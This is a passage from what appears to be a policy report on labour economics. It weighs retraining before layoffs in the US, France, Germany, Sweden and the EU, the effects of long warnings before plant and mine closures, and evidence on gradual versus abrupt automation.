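| Workers who keep their jobs also gain $5,000 from the course | 33% |
| The early course costs $5,000 | 25% |
| Late training reaches only half of displaced workers | 40% |
| Early training is worth only $2,000 more than late training | 83% |
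| The budget is fixed and too small to train every displaced worker | 67% |

Rough figures from TAA give a threshold of about 61%. Two years of TAA training cost about $20,000, and getting a trainee back to work 32 weeks sooner would have been worth about $13,000. The threshold would be lower if the government also counted what it would save on income support.

It is hard to find a group in which that many people will lose their jobs, even shortly before layoffs. Everyone in the German trial of early caseworker meetings had registered as expecting to lose a job, yet 42% were still with the same employer six months later. At most 58%, then, were the people early retraining is meant to help. In the workforce as a whole, only 1% to 7% of workers are displaced each year, according to the OECD. With q at 5%, workers who keep their jobs would each have to gain about $9,500 from the $10,000 course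 for early training to be the better choice. Courses open to everyone therefore need to be justified as ordinary adult education, because protection against layoffs adds only a small benefit.

Deadweight also arises when trainees lose their jobs but would have found equally good ones without a course, or when employers would have paid for the training themselves. However, training people who were not at risk is less wasteful when a firm has to cut a fixed number of jobs, because if one of them leaves for a new occupation, a colleague who wanted to stay may keep their job.

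### Why so few Americans trained before layoff

In 2009 Congress allowed TAA to train workers at certified plants who still had their jobs but were individually threatened with layoff. Researchers visited 14 states between late 2009 and spring 2010 for *The Evaluation of the Implementation of the Trade and Globalization Adjustment Assistance* (D'Amico, Geckeler and colleagues, 2012). Most of the staff they interviewed welcomed the change, but all said that hardly anyone used it. Of the participants who entered under the new rules, 1.6% had trained before layoff. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some states' computer systems could not yet record this kind of training.

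The most common reason staff gave was that workers could not find courses that fitted around their shifts. Evening classes clashed with family duties. Officials in Texas thought workplace courses would have helped.

States also had trouble finding the workers, because some employers' lists left out anyone who had not yet lost a job. Some officials were uneasy about spending TAA money on people who might never be laid off, although the Labor Department had issued guidance on such cases.

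In 2009 Congress also allowed part-time courses, which might have suited people who still had jobs. But TAA paid income support only to full-time trainees, so a worker who began a part-time course while still employed would have had to switch to full-time study after the layoff to receive it. Staff in one state doubted that part-time trainees could finish within the three years of benefits.

These interviews took place in a deep recession and within about a year of the change, when states were still learning to run the new option. They explain why few people used it but don't show whether it helped those who did.

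Massachusetts had strict rules to limit deadweight. Under the Massachusetts TAA Unit's *Incumbent Workers, Apprenticeship and Remedial Training under TAA*, a worker needed a layoff notice, a place on a company list or a declaration from the employer that the job was under threat. The state checked with the employer again before paying for each new part of the course. If the threat had passed, the worker could finish the part already paid for but received no further funding unless the threat returned.

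Checks like these ensure that a high share of trainees are at real risk of layoff, but workers still bear much of the uncertainty. Someone halfway through a nursing course could lose funding because their plant had won a new order. Massachusetts also allowed only one training programme per certificate, so a worker who chose a course while still employed, then found after the layoff that it would not lead to a job, could not start another. Workers who were unsure what to study were therefore safer waiting until after the layoff to choose.

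In a rule that took effect on 21 September 2020, the U.S. Department of Labor (2020) set out a formal framework for helping threatened workers to retrain and look for work before they lost their jobs. The department had previously run TAA's newer provisions through guidance to the states. In July 2022, only 21 months after the rule took effect, TAA closed to anyone who still had a job.

### France asked employers to name the jobs at risk

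France's Transitions collectives scheme, which began in January 2021, removed the main obstacles that American workers faced. It lets people train on full pay for up to two years. The employer lists the occupations at risk in the firm, and workers in those occupations can volunteer to train for a job in demand locally. Turlan (2022) explains in *Collective transition* that workers keep their contract and can return to the firm after the course. The state covers all or part of the wages and course fees, depending on the firm's size.

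Even so, only 64 companies had registered by the end of summer 2021. In February 2022 the labour ministry made the scheme easier to join, for example by letting employers with fewer than 300 staff draw up the list without a company agreement. It also added a version for workers who take mobility leave, a period for moving to another job during which the employer pays at least 65% of their wages.

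The changes made little difference. *Transitions professionnelles*, a report by France's social affairs inspectorate (Bourguignon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024), found that the scheme funded 352 people in 2023 at a cost of €12 million, or about €34,000 each. It recommended abolishing the scheme and using an existing training fund to help workers at struggling firms.

Transitions Pro Nouvelle-Aquitaine's *Transitions collectives* (2024) reports that officials identified 2,000 firms in difficulty in the south-western region between 2021 and 2024 and contacted them all.

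| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Firms contacted | 2,000 |
| Firms that joined | 46 |
| Workers who heard about the scheme at a meeting | About 1,000 |
| Workers who then saw a careers adviser | Nearly 200 |
| Workers who applied for funding | About 100 |

One firm in 43 joined the scheme, and about one in ten of the workers who attended a meeting applied. By far the largest drop in participation came before any worker had heard of the scheme.

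Firms gave several reasons for staying out. They saw the scheme as a label for failing companies, and they worried that too many workers would leave and hurt production. Others could not forecast far enough ahead, and some of these later laid off workers they could have enrolled. Bourguignon and colleagues add that employers did not want to send a bad signal to business partners or their own staff by publishing a list of occupations they expected to cut. In the 1980s, American employers voiced much the same fear about giving notice of layoffs.

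Short-time work was also more attractive to employers during the pandemic. It could come with funded training, and it let firms keep their workers' skills. An employer who expected business to recover had little reason to help workers move elsewhere.

Take-up could be low even when the employer took part and the new jobs were real. The carmaker Stellantis planned to stop production at its plant in Douvrin, northern France, at the end of 2025. ACC, a battery maker that Stellantis partly owns, was setting up a factory. A collective agreement provided for 252 workers to transfer to ACC by the end of 2023 and 452 by the end of 2024, after 420 hours of training. Of the 240 workers who volunteered for interviews and screening, 32 had enrolled in the training and been hired by ACC when the inspectors reported. The scheme contributed a modest sum of about €13,500 per worker.

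ACC was also choosing whom it wanted, so the other 208 volunteers at Douvrin didn't necessarily turn the training down. The inspectors' explanation is that people who have done one job for many years need close individual support to move to another. At Stellantis and Clariane, a care company, fewer than 20% of the workers who volunteered for a move started a course.

There is less evidence on what happened to people after they trained. Turlan describes a study of participants in the Paris region in 2021–22. Their courses lasted 8.5 months on average, 84% were satisfied and 44% had already found a new job. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have found one anyway. The participants were also unusual, as 87% were women and 81% worked for firms with more than 300 staff.

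The few people who took part in Nouvelle-Aquitaine were at least close to those the scheme was meant for. More than 40% were manual workers, and more than a third were over 45. One was a sports instructor, the only employee of a club hit hard by the pandemic, who spent nearly 18 months training in electrical work and plumbing. As of late 2024, the ministry had not said whether the scheme would continue in 2025.

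### Germany trained people to stay, and Sweden let workers choose

Germany took a different approach from France. Its Qualifizierungsgeld, or "qualification allowance", replaces part of a worker's wages while they train for a new role at the same firm. Employers can use it without publicly suggesting that people should leave. It also makes success harder to judge, because a trainee who stays may never have been at risk of losing their job.

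The allowance took effect on 1 April 2024, according to BDA (2024), the confederation of German employers. Bitkom (2025), a technology industry association, reports that 61,517 employees began state-supported training that year, almost 35% more than in 2023. It attributes much of the rise to new rules introduced in 2024. But the total includes employees trained under other subsidies, and it doesn't show how many of the trainees' jobs were at risk. It is therefore evidence that German firms will use public money to train their staff, but not that they will use it to prevent layoffs.

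In Sweden the employer has no such role. Since October 2022, people with a long work record have been able to apply for a grant, and an optional loan, to take time out and study. CSN, the state agency for student finance, paid the first grants for studies from January 2023. By the time it delivered its final report on the launch, 68,900 people had applied. France's scheme for workers whose jobs were at risk funded a few hundred people a year, although France has more than six times Sweden's population.

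The Swedish applicants, however, were mostly highly educated and worked in occupations at low risk from AI, according to a study of the first two application rounds by SNS (2024), a Swedish research institute. People at higher risk of unemployment were only slightly more likely to apply. The applicants who received support generally had more education and a lower risk of unemployment than those who were rejected.

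By the break-even rule, a scheme like this has to pay for itself mostly through its benefits to people who would have kept their jobs. It may well do so, since helping a nurse specialise or a technician become an engineer can be worth the cost. But it is a poor way to reach workers before a layoff. In Sveriges riksdag's *Ett effektivare omställningsstudiestöd*, a parliamentary committee backed changes planned for January 2025 that would simplify the rules and open the support to more people in occupations short of workers. Neither change is aimed at people whose jobs are at risk.

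### Do workers in threatened jobs seek training themselves?

The Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, reports that nearly a fifth of the country's workforce is preparing a career change and a third is considering one. The figures cover all workers, and those who want to change careers are often not the ones who will be forced to.

French workers who arrange long courses for themselves tend to be young and well educated. Every worker in France has a personal training account, and in 2023 more than 47,000 employees used theirs for courses of over 150 hours. Bourguignon and colleagues found that 54% of them had been through higher education and that two-thirds were between 26 and 45. Workers in TAA had a median age of 52, and they typically had more than eight years in the threatened job and no qualification beyond high school.

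Pay during the course may affect who applies. France also has an individual retraining leave that covers both wages and fees, and about 65% of its applicants had no more than a school-leaving certificate. This is only a correlation, and the Swedish grant draws mainly graduates even though it also replaces much of their lost income. Workers with little schooling may need a wage to be able to train, but the wage may not be enough to persuade them.

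American case managers told D'Amico and colleagues that the prospect of remedial classes frightened workers who had struggled in school as children, and led some of them to reconsider their training goals. Other workers were grieving for a job they had held for decades and needed time before they could think about a new one.

Encouragement and experience seem to make workers more interested in training. Staff in one state guessed that only about 10% of TAA participants arrived knowing they wanted training, but that about 70% eventually showed some interest. These workers had already lost their jobs, however, and many became interested only after a long job search had failed, which workers still at the plant haven't experienced. The figures are also only staff impressions from one office during a severe recession.

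Workers whose jobs are at risk are much more willing to look for another job than for a course. In the German survey of people who later lost their jobs, about four in five had searched while still employed. For many of them, moving quickly was the sensible choice. Retraining schemes most need to reach the workers whose search is likely to fail, but those workers can't know this yet. The French and American experience suggests that someone has to approach them at work and that the offer needs to include paid time off.

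### The EU opens its fund to people who still have jobs

The European Union is now trying a version of this for large layoffs. Until this year, its Globalisation Adjustment Fund, set up in 2007, helped only people who had already lost their jobs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1139 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 21 May, extends the fund to workers facing "imminent job displacement", meaning those whose jobs are due to be cut under redundancy plans that the employer has already given in writing to the workers' representatives.

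The firm has to start the process by asking its government to apply to the European Commission. The government must pass on every complete request without adding conditions. The firm must normally be planning at least 200 redundancies in one country, although the rules are looser for small labour markets and smaller companies. It can include workers at its suppliers and direct customers if they are losing their jobs for the same reason.

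The money can pay for training, careers advice, job-search help and mentoring. It cannot pay allowances or subsidise short-time work, so trainees depend on their employer for a wage while they study. The firm must also pay the share of the cost that the fund does not cover, without help from its government. This condition is awkward because, according to the regulation, such firms often lack the money to offer this help alone.

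To protect its budget, the fund gives each firm at most €4 million per country per year, which comes to €20,000 per worker for 200 workers but only €2,000 per worker for 2,000. It also reserves at least 40% of its annual maximum for people who have already lost their jobs, though any of that money still unused at the end of June can go to workers whose jobs are at risk.

Waiting for a formal redundancy plan solves much of the targeting problem, because most workers covered by the plan will probably lose their jobs. It should also make firms less reluctant to ask for help than they were in France, because a company that has already announced 200 redundancies reveals little by asking.

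The application process is slow. A firm has 14 weeks to make its request after it sends the plan to the authorities. The government then has 15 working days to apply, and the Commission has 50 more to assess a complete application. A case that used all the time allowed would take 27 weeks, and the EU would still have to approve the money. By then, many American workers would have been out of work for months, as would many Europeans with short notice.

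Two provisions reduce the effect of the delay. Workers stay eligible after their jobs end, and the fund can cover spending from the day the firm starts the measures, even if that is before the decision. A firm that starts early takes the risk that the EU will refuse the funding. A firm that can't afford that risk will wait, and some of its workers will then get their training only after they have been laid off.

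The scheme may not last long enough to provide much conclusive evidence, because the fund's current rules expire at the end of 2027. But it should produce a figure that the older programmes lacked, because final reports must show how many of the trainees in work are with a new employer, in a new role at the old firm or in the same role as before. The last group gives a rough measure of deadweight, meaning training for people who would have kept their jobs anyway, though it will include some whose jobs survived only because colleagues retrained and left. There is no comparison group to show how the other trainees would have done without the course.

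## Did places warned years before a closure do better?

The EU's new fund can help workers once their employer has drawn up a redundancy plan. People in some mining and manufacturing towns knew years earlier that their main employer was leaving. A long warning gave suppliers time to find other customers and governments time to organise help, but it did not protect older, lower-skilled workers from large and lasting losses. Most of this evidence comes from comparing cases that also differ in many other ways. Two studies, one of Australian car workers and one of two Swedish closures, support causal claims, but neither isolates the effect of the warning.

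| Closure | First clear warning | End of work | Jobs at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian car plants | 2013–14 | 2016–17 | About 14,000, including suppliers |
| Hazelwood power station, Australia | November 2016 | March 2017 | 750 |
| MG Rover, England | Crisis in 2000 | April 2005 | About 6,000, plus suppliers |
| Redcar steelworks, England | September 2015 | October 2015 | About 2,200 |
| Port Talbot blast furnaces, Wales | September 2023 | July–September 2024 | Up to 2,800 |
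| Limburg coal mines, Netherlands | December 1965 | By 1974 | About 45,000 |
| Last German hard-coal mines, mostly in the Ruhr | 2007 | 2018 | Over 30,000 |

### More than three years for car workers, five months at Hazelwood

Between May 2013 and February 2014, Ford, Toyota and General Motors (which made Holden cars) announced that they would stop making cars in Australia. The last plants closed in October 2017. A review by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *The Transition of the Australian Car Manufacturing Sector* (2020), puts support from governments and carmakers at about A$380 million, or about A$27,000 for each job lost, although part of it went to firms. Many of the programmes began up to three years before the closures, with career advisers working inside the plants.

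Between 63% and 75% of the carmakers' workers took some formal training before they left. At Toyota, about 70% of the training was for licences and short skill sets, such as forklift driving. Few people took full qualifications before the closure. Classes were mostly outside working hours, an obstacle that also kept American workers out of TAA training before layoff, and many people did not yet know what job they would be training for. A long warning does not remove that uncertainty, because a worker choosing a course in 2014 could not know who would be hiring in late 2017.

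*Worker Impacts from the Shutdown of a National Manufacturing Industry* (Abayasekara, de New and Johnston, 2025) uses tax records to follow 4,115 blue-collar car workers who lived near the plants in 2010–11. It matches each one to a worker in the same occupation in construction or another manufacturing industry, elsewhere in the same two states. The two groups had followed similar paths before the announcements, so the shutdown probably caused the later differences.

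| Difference from matched workers | Lower-skilled | Older lower-skilled | Higher-skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work, 2018–19 | −7.4 points | −11.5 points | −4.6 points |
| In work, 2021–22 | −2.6 points | −4.6 points | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Pay of those with a salary, 2017–18 | −36% | −44% | −16% |
| Pay of those with a salary, 2021–22 | −20% | Nearly −30% | −9% |

Younger higher-skilled workers did much better, and their pay recovered within two years. The estimates probably understate what a displaced worker lost, because some of the 4,115 workers may have kept their jobs. The estimates also exclude anyone over 54 in 2010–11.

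Little changed between the announcements and the closures. By 2015–16 the share of lower-skilled workers who had changed occupation was 4.7 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, and the pay of those still earning a salary was already falling. Higher-skilled workers mostly stayed where they were. The redundancy terms may explain why so little changed. Packages were typically worth between A$80,000 and A$117,000, and workers who stayed until the end could get more. That kept the plants running but gave workers a reason not to act on the warning.

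The early support may have done more for workers' health than for their pay. Studies of other plant closures usually find that mental health gets worse, but Abayasekara and colleagues found no rise in the use of therapy or psychiatric medication. They suggest that counselling at the plants may have helped, and that people feel less shame when a whole industry closes.

Workers at Hazelwood, a coal-fired power station in Victoria's Latrobe Valley, had much less time. Its French owner, Engie, announced in November 2016 that the station and its mine would close at the end of the following March. According to a committee of the Parliament of Victoria, the site had 300 contractors and 450 permanent employees, who on average were 52 years old and had worked there for 25 years.

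The state government had to design its response in a hurry. Its first package was A$266 million, including A$22 million for helping workers and A$20 million mainly for moving them to other power stations. Those two items together were worth A$56,000 per worker, twice the figure for the car industry. Most of the rest was for the local economy and public facilities, and the largest item was A$65 million for sport and community projects. State investment eventually totalled A$1.6 billion, according to Oxford Economics Australia's *Regional Economic Transition Analysis* (2025), a report for the federal government.

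Many Hazelwood workers were slow to find jobs. The World Resources Institute's *Australia's Latrobe Valley* reports that up to 74% were either in work or not looking for it in 2019, so at least a quarter were still looking. By March 2021, 79% had a job and 16% were looking. A union official told the committee that some had found only short-term casual work. Only about 13% of the carmakers' workers were looking for a job a year after leaving.

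Wiseman, Workman and colleagues (2020) conclude in *After the Hazelwood coal fired power station closure* that longer notice would have made the task "far easier". That is plausible, but they had no similar closure with longer notice for comparison. The closure was also less of a surprise than the five months' notice suggests. The station was originally due to close in 2009, and in 2010 the state government promised to close it in phases, then lost an election. After neither closure happened, workers had good reason to ignore further talk of one.

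### Did the extra years save suppliers?

The strongest claims that a long warning helps concern the firms that sold parts to the carmakers. In 2014 the Australian government estimated that the closures could eliminate 27,500 jobs, 20,900 of them at suppliers. The actual loss was about 14,000. The official review lists about 5,900 job losses at the carmakers, which leaves roughly 8,100 at suppliers. Fewer than a quarter of the suppliers had closed by May 2019.

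The review attributes this largely to the long lead time, which let suppliers find other markets. Governments helped with grants, including A$20 million from a federal diversification programme. About 75% of the businesses in another scheme were still trading, though with fewer workers, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian automotive industry report* (2020).

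Suppliers did better than the government had feared, but these figures don't show how many would have failed without the warning or the grants. The 2014 figure was an estimate of what could happen, and it may have been too pessimistic. The Australian dollar also fell sharply after 2013, which made it easier for suppliers to export.

Supporters of early diversification make a similar claim about MG Rover, a carmaker in Birmingham. BMW sold it in 2000 after heavy losses, and the British government knew it was unlikely to last without a partner. Over the next five years, a task force and the regional development agency encouraged suppliers to depend less on the company, which collapsed in April 2005. *Life after Longbridge* (Bailey, Chapain and colleagues, 2008) repeats an estimate that this early work "may" have saved 10,000 to 12,000 jobs in the supply chain.

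The estimate seems to come from subtracting actual job losses from forecast ones. According to the Birmingham Post, closure in 2000 might have cost the region more than 20,000 jobs, while the closure in 2005 cost just under 10,000. The larger number is a guess, since the 2000 closure never happened. *The MG Rover Closure and Policy Response*, by Bentley, Bailey and de Ruyter, gives different figures: up to 12,000 jobs thought to be at risk and about 8,500 lost, a difference of only about 3,500. The 12,000 figure may date from 2005, when many suppliers had already adjusted, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. But the number of jobs "saved" depends on which forecast is used.

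The subtraction also counts jobs as saved if they were lost before the closure. If a supplier cut 50 jobs in 2003 because MG Rover was ordering less, those jobs were at risk in 2000 but were not among the jobs lost in 2005. The error could be large, because the region's wider car industry may have lost as many as 35,000 jobs between 2000 and 2005.

Some of the remaining jobs probably survived because suppliers had found other customers. *The closure of MG Rover* (2006), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, notes that suppliers needed less training than officials had expected, which is consistent with this explanation. But a supplier with a failing customer has good reason to look for new ones without being told to. Measuring the task force's effect would require comparing suppliers it helped with suppliers it didn't help that had depended just as heavily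 on MG Rover. The evidence on MG Rover's own employees is weak too. What Works Growth's *Responding to major job losses*, a review of 11 evaluations from Europe and the United States, found no British study of support for displaced workers that met its standards.

Those employees got five more years of wages but little preparation. The government began detailed planning for a collapse only in December 2004, four months before it happened. The National Audit Office thought the government could have drawn up full plans earlier. Public bodies then set aside £171 million and by early 2006 expected to spend about £146 million. That included £55 million in redundancy payments and compensation, £37 million mainly in grants to former suppliers, and £25 million for training.

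Three years after the closure, Bailey and colleagues interviewed 204 former MG Rover workers. About 90% were back in work. After inflation, those in full-time jobs earned an average of £5,640 a year less than before, although a third of respondents reported a higher salary. People who had found work quickly earned more and were more likely to be using their old skills, but they may have been the most employable to begin with.

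### Steelmaking at Redcar and Port Talbot

The steelworks at Redcar, in north-east England, stopped production in September 2015, and its owner, SSI, went into liquidation two weeks later. About 2,200 people lost their jobs with almost no warning. The government offered up to £80 million, part of which went on statutory redundancy pay that SSI could not cover. Most of those who claimed unemployment benefit stopped claiming it within about a year, but they may not have found jobs, or jobs that paid as well as steelmaking.

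Port Talbot, in south Wales, had more time. In September 2023 Tata Steel, which owns the steelworks there, agreed with the government to replace the blast furnaces with an electric furnace, which needs far fewer people. Tata confirmed the closures in January 2024 and shut the second blast furnace that September. The government and Tata provided £100 million for workers and the local area, and Tata offered better redundancy terms than the legal minimum. Most of those who left took voluntary redundancy.

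Even if Port Talbot's workers turn out to have done better, it will be hard to tell whether the warning was the reason. Tata was still in business, so it could pay for generous terms, keep some people on and ask for volunteers, while SSI could do none of this. Companies that can plan a closure a year ahead can usually also afford to soften it, so long notice and good severance tend to go together. It is also too early to compare lasting effects on pay.

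### Replacement jobs in Limburg and Sweden

In December 1965 the Dutch economics minister, Joop den Uyl, told the mining towns of South Limburg that their coal mines would close, but promised that new jobs would come first. The state mining company expanded its chemicals business, and the vehicle maker DAF opened a subsidised car factory at Born. The government also moved part of the national statistics office and the civil servants' pension fund to Heerlen, in the middle of the coalfield.

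When the last mine closed in 1974, new jobs had not kept up with the losses. Many of the new jobs suited younger people or office workers better than long-time miners, and the recession that followed the 1973 oil crisis slowed hiring further. Unemployment in the region stayed above the national average for years. Nine years was enough time to attract employers, but it did not ensure that they would hire former miners.

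Sweden provides better evidence on replacement jobs. When the Uddevalla shipyard closed in the 1980s, the government used tax rebates to bring a Volvo car factory to the site and built a motorway to Gothenburg. What Works Growth puts the cost at about £131 million, or £60,000 per displaced worker, of which only about £5,000 went on training and help with finding work. The evaluation it summarises compared these workers with people who had lost their jobs in other Swedish closures. The share in work was higher among the Uddevalla workers, by 3.4 percentage points at first, 6.2 points in 1989 and 10 points in 1999. Their earnings in 1999 were 20% higher, entirely because more of them had jobs.

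The same evaluation covered LKAB, a mining company that laid off about 1,800 people, most of them in 1983. The programme cost about £15,000 per worker and went mainly on creating jobs. For the first few years these workers did worse than the comparison group, but by 1999 their employment rate was 7.9 percentage points higher. The evaluation suggests the gain was delayed because many of the miners lacked a basic education and spent time getting one.

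Both estimates assume that the workers would otherwise have fared like people displaced elsewhere in Sweden, most of whom lost their jobs a few years later. If that is right, paying for new jobs can help workers for a long time. This approach does not seem to require years of warning, since most of the help at both sites came after the job cuts had been decided or had begun.

### What early retirement hid

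Governments have often dealt with closures that take years by letting older workers retire early. West Germany's hard-coal mines employed about 600,000 people in the late 1950s, mostly in the Ruhr. In 2007 the federal government, the mining states, the company and the union agreed to end coal subsidies by 2018, and the last mine closed in December 2018. The company avoided compulsory layoffs throughout. Underground miners could leave from the age of 50 with an allowance for up to five years, until their pension began, and younger miners moved to pits that were still open.

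This protected the miners well, but subsidies to German hard coal came to more than €100 billion over the decades, much of it spent on keeping unprofitable mines open. Wiseman and colleagues cite the Ruhr as an example of how cleaning up old industrial sites can help environmental businesses grow, but unemployment in the region is still well above the German average. A miner who retires at 50 doesn't count as unemployed, but the town still loses a job that a school-leaver might have taken.

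Retirement can also make a closure look better in employment figures, because surveys often leave out people who are not looking for work. The headline result for the Australian carmakers, that 84% of workers had a job after 12 months, covers only those in the job market. About 67% of all the workers surveyed had a job. The difference also matters in a comparison with Mitsubishi, which closed an Australian car plant in 2008 with about two months' notice.

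| Closure | Warning | When surveyed | Share of all workers in work | Share of those in the job market in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi, 2008 | 2 months | After 12 months | At least 54% | At least 77% |
| Ford, Holden and Toyota, 2016–17 | Over 3 years | After 12 months | 67% | 84% |
| Hazelwood, 2017 | 5 months | After 4 years | 79% | 83% |

The gap between the two groups of car workers is about 13 points when all workers are counted but at most 7 points among those in the job market, so about half of it reflects a difference in how many people had stopped looking for work. The rest may not be due to the warning, because the Mitsubishi workers were surveyed during the global financial crisis. Irving (2022), in *Plant closures in Australia's automotive industry*, also stresses the "remarkable similarities" in workers' employment outcomes. Only 5% of the Hazelwood workers had retired,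 surprisingly few given their average age. But that figure comes from the service that helped workers find jobs, and people who had decided to retire had less reason to use it.

Some of these workers did not retire freely. Among the carmakers' workers, the share who had retired rose from 6% after three months to about 9% after a year, as people reassessed their chances of finding a job. The official review counts retirement as a "successful transition", along with work and study, which gives a success rate of 86%. That is fair for someone who had planned to retire at 60, but misleading for someone who gave up after months of applying for jobs.

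Early retirement can nonetheless shift job losses to the people who mind them least. After Hazelwood closed, the state, unions and neighbouring power stations set up a scheme that let older workers at those stations retire early and Hazelwood workers take their places. It created no new jobs, but it placed 90 Hazelwood workers, against a target of 150. According to the mining union, 230 people had asked to retire, so the limit was how many the companies were willing to release.

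A long warning makes this easier, because more people reach retirement age before the closure. Oxford Economics Australia expects the Latrobe Valley to lose 650 coal and power jobs by 2035 but thinks only about 300 workers will need new ones. It assumes the other 350, who are already 55 or older, will have retired by then. But it notes that older workers without degrees are among those most at risk of long unemployment. If some of the 350 can't afford to retire, more workers will need help than planned.

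### What else differed between the closures

As is typical of these cases, the car plants and Hazelwood are hard to compare because they differed in more than the notice workers received. The car plants were in or near large cities, where former workers had many other potential employers. The Latrobe Valley had lost about 8,000 power jobs after privatisation in the 1990s and had never fully recovered. Hazelwood's permanent staff were also older, with an average age of 52 against 43 at Holden's main plant. Both differences would have made it harder for Hazelwood's workers to find jobs even if they had been given three years' notice.

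Spending differed in the other direction. State and federal governments initially promised about A$309 million after Hazelwood closed, or more than A$400,000 for each worker on the site. Most of it was meant for the whole valley, so it is hard to say how much it helped the people who had lost their jobs. The number of people looking for work at once also matters. Neighbouring stations could take on 90 of the 750 workers Hazelwood released, but they could not have done much for thousands.

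Studies of individual programmes don't settle the question of timing either. What Works Growth found mixed results for job-search advice given before redundancy. In Spain, the advice was associated with two to three more months of unemployment but higher pay afterwards, and in the Netherlands it had no effect overall. Retraining after redundancy raised employment or earnings in four out of five evaluations. But the early programmes offered mostly advice and the later ones mostly training, so the difference may come from the kind of help rather than its timing.

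A fairer comparison will soon be possible in the Latrobe Valley. Yallourn, a power station close to Hazelwood, is due to close in 2028, and its owner gave seven years' notice in March 2021. It has about 1,000 workers, half of them contractors, in much the same jobs as Hazelwood's workers had. The Mining and Energy Union's *Joint Unions Submission Yallourn COI Consultation* (2026) urges governments not to repeat the mistakes of 2017. The comparison will be imperfect because Yallourn's workers will have one fewer power station to move to than Hazelwood's did. But researchers could use tax records to follow both groups for years, including the people who retire.

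## Does slower change protect workers more than earlier help?

Yallourn's workers have had years to prepare, but their power station will still close. Slowing the change would let workers keep their wages for longer, and more of them would retire before losing their jobs. Evidence from past automation suggests that gradual change hurts workers less. In economic models, a temporary tax on automation can help displaced workers more than a bigger general safety net, though aid that reached only those workers would do better still.

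No study has directly compared slower change with earlier help, and most of the argument about pace comes from models. The studies of telephone operators and Dutch firms support causal claims about how automation affected workers, while the evidence on the agreements of about 1960 comes from case comparisons.

### Telephone operators, one city at a time

In 1920 telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In the late 1910s AT&T, the dominant phone company, began replacing them with mechanical switches that callers controlled by turning a dial. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) dates the invention of the mechanical switch to the 1880s, so full adoption took nearly a century. About 32% of AT&T's telephones had dial service in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and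 the last ones got it in 1978.

Within a city, however, the change was abrupt. After two or three years of preparation, the company usually switched a small or medium-sized city to dialling in a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used such differences in timing to compare 2,846 cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Population largely determined which cities switched. After adjusting for population, they found that young women's employment had followed similar paths in cities that switched and cities that did not before the change, which supports interpreting later differences as effects of the switch.

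The researchers linked census records through family trees on a genealogy website so that they could follow women who changed their names at marriage. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators in the cities that switched were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be in the same job. Those who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

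Women over 25 fared worst and were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. A 1933 government survey gives some idea of the first year. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

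Young women who entered the labour market later did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched, but the share of young women in work did not. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about the same, or took lower-paid jobs such as serving food. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The limited wage data show no general fall in pay.

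Conditions favoured this recovery. Only about 2% of young women's jobs in these cities were operator jobs, and offices were hiring. Jobs came back less readily in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

AT&T could have avoided many layoffs by not replacing operators who left. Its internal memos put turnover at up to 40% a year. At that rate, if every operator had been equally likely to leave, a hiring freeze of two to three years would have removed 64% to 78% of the staff, about as many as the machines replaced. But older operators were more likely to stay, and they most often ended up without work. A few years of natural turnover can therefore prevent most layoffs and still leave career employees at risk of losing their jobs. The study can't show whether a slower switch would have helped older operators, because nearly every city it covers switched all at once.

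### Dutch firms that automated gradually

Automation inside a firm can displace people more slowly. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) followed workers at Dutch firms between 2000 and 2016. Firms tend to automate in bursts, so the researchers looked for years when a firm spent at least three times its usual share of costs on outside automation services. They compared people who had worked at the firm for at least three years with similar workers at firms whose burst came at another time.

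*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2023) found that the average worker at an automating firm lost 9% of one year's earnings over five years. The remaining results are from the paper's 2020 draft, which put the loss at 10%. Workers spent about 13 more days without work over the five years, but their daily pay did not clearly fall. Benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings. The chance of having retired early rose by 0.3 percentage points, from about 1.7%. Older workers lost more than average, while people hired in the previous three years lost nothing on average.

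Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023) note in *Automatic Reaction*, another version of the Dutch study, that automation works more gradually than a mass layoff and displaces far fewer people. The losses per worker are hard to compare because Barreto and colleagues' estimate for mass layoffs, about 1.7 years' earnings, is per displaced worker, while the Dutch figure also covers everyone who kept their job.

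The later wages of workers who left are a better clue. In the Netherlands, mass layoffs lower later wages, but automation did not clearly do so. This would fit if people find better jobs when only a few are looking at a time than when hundreds are. But people who leave gradually may also be more employable or already have another offer. The study estimates the causal effect of automation, but not the effect of its slow pace.

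### Two agreements from about 1960

In 1959 the American meatpacker Armour, which was closing old plants, agreed with its two main unions to pay up to $500,000 into an automation fund. A joint committee with a neutral chairman used the money to study how automation affected workers and to test retraining and transfers.

The first test came when Armour closed its Oklahoma City plant in 1960. The committee reported that about 170 of roughly 400 workers applied for retraining, and that tests suggested only about 60 of the applicants would benefit. It told the other applicants that their best chance was casual manual work. A new contract in 1961 added 90 days' notice of closures, better rights to move to other plants and weekly pay for people waiting to transfer.

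Dockers on the West Coast made a different bargain in 1960. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, employers could bring in machines and drop rules that required more men than a job needed. In return, they paid about $29 million over five and a half years. The agreement protected fully registered dockers from layoffs caused by machines, guaranteed them a minimum weekly income and gave long-serving men $7,920 when they retired. Trade grew so fast that employers never had to pay anything under the income guarantee. But casual workers and those with less seniority had none of this protection, and in 1971, as containers reduced the work, the union went on strike.

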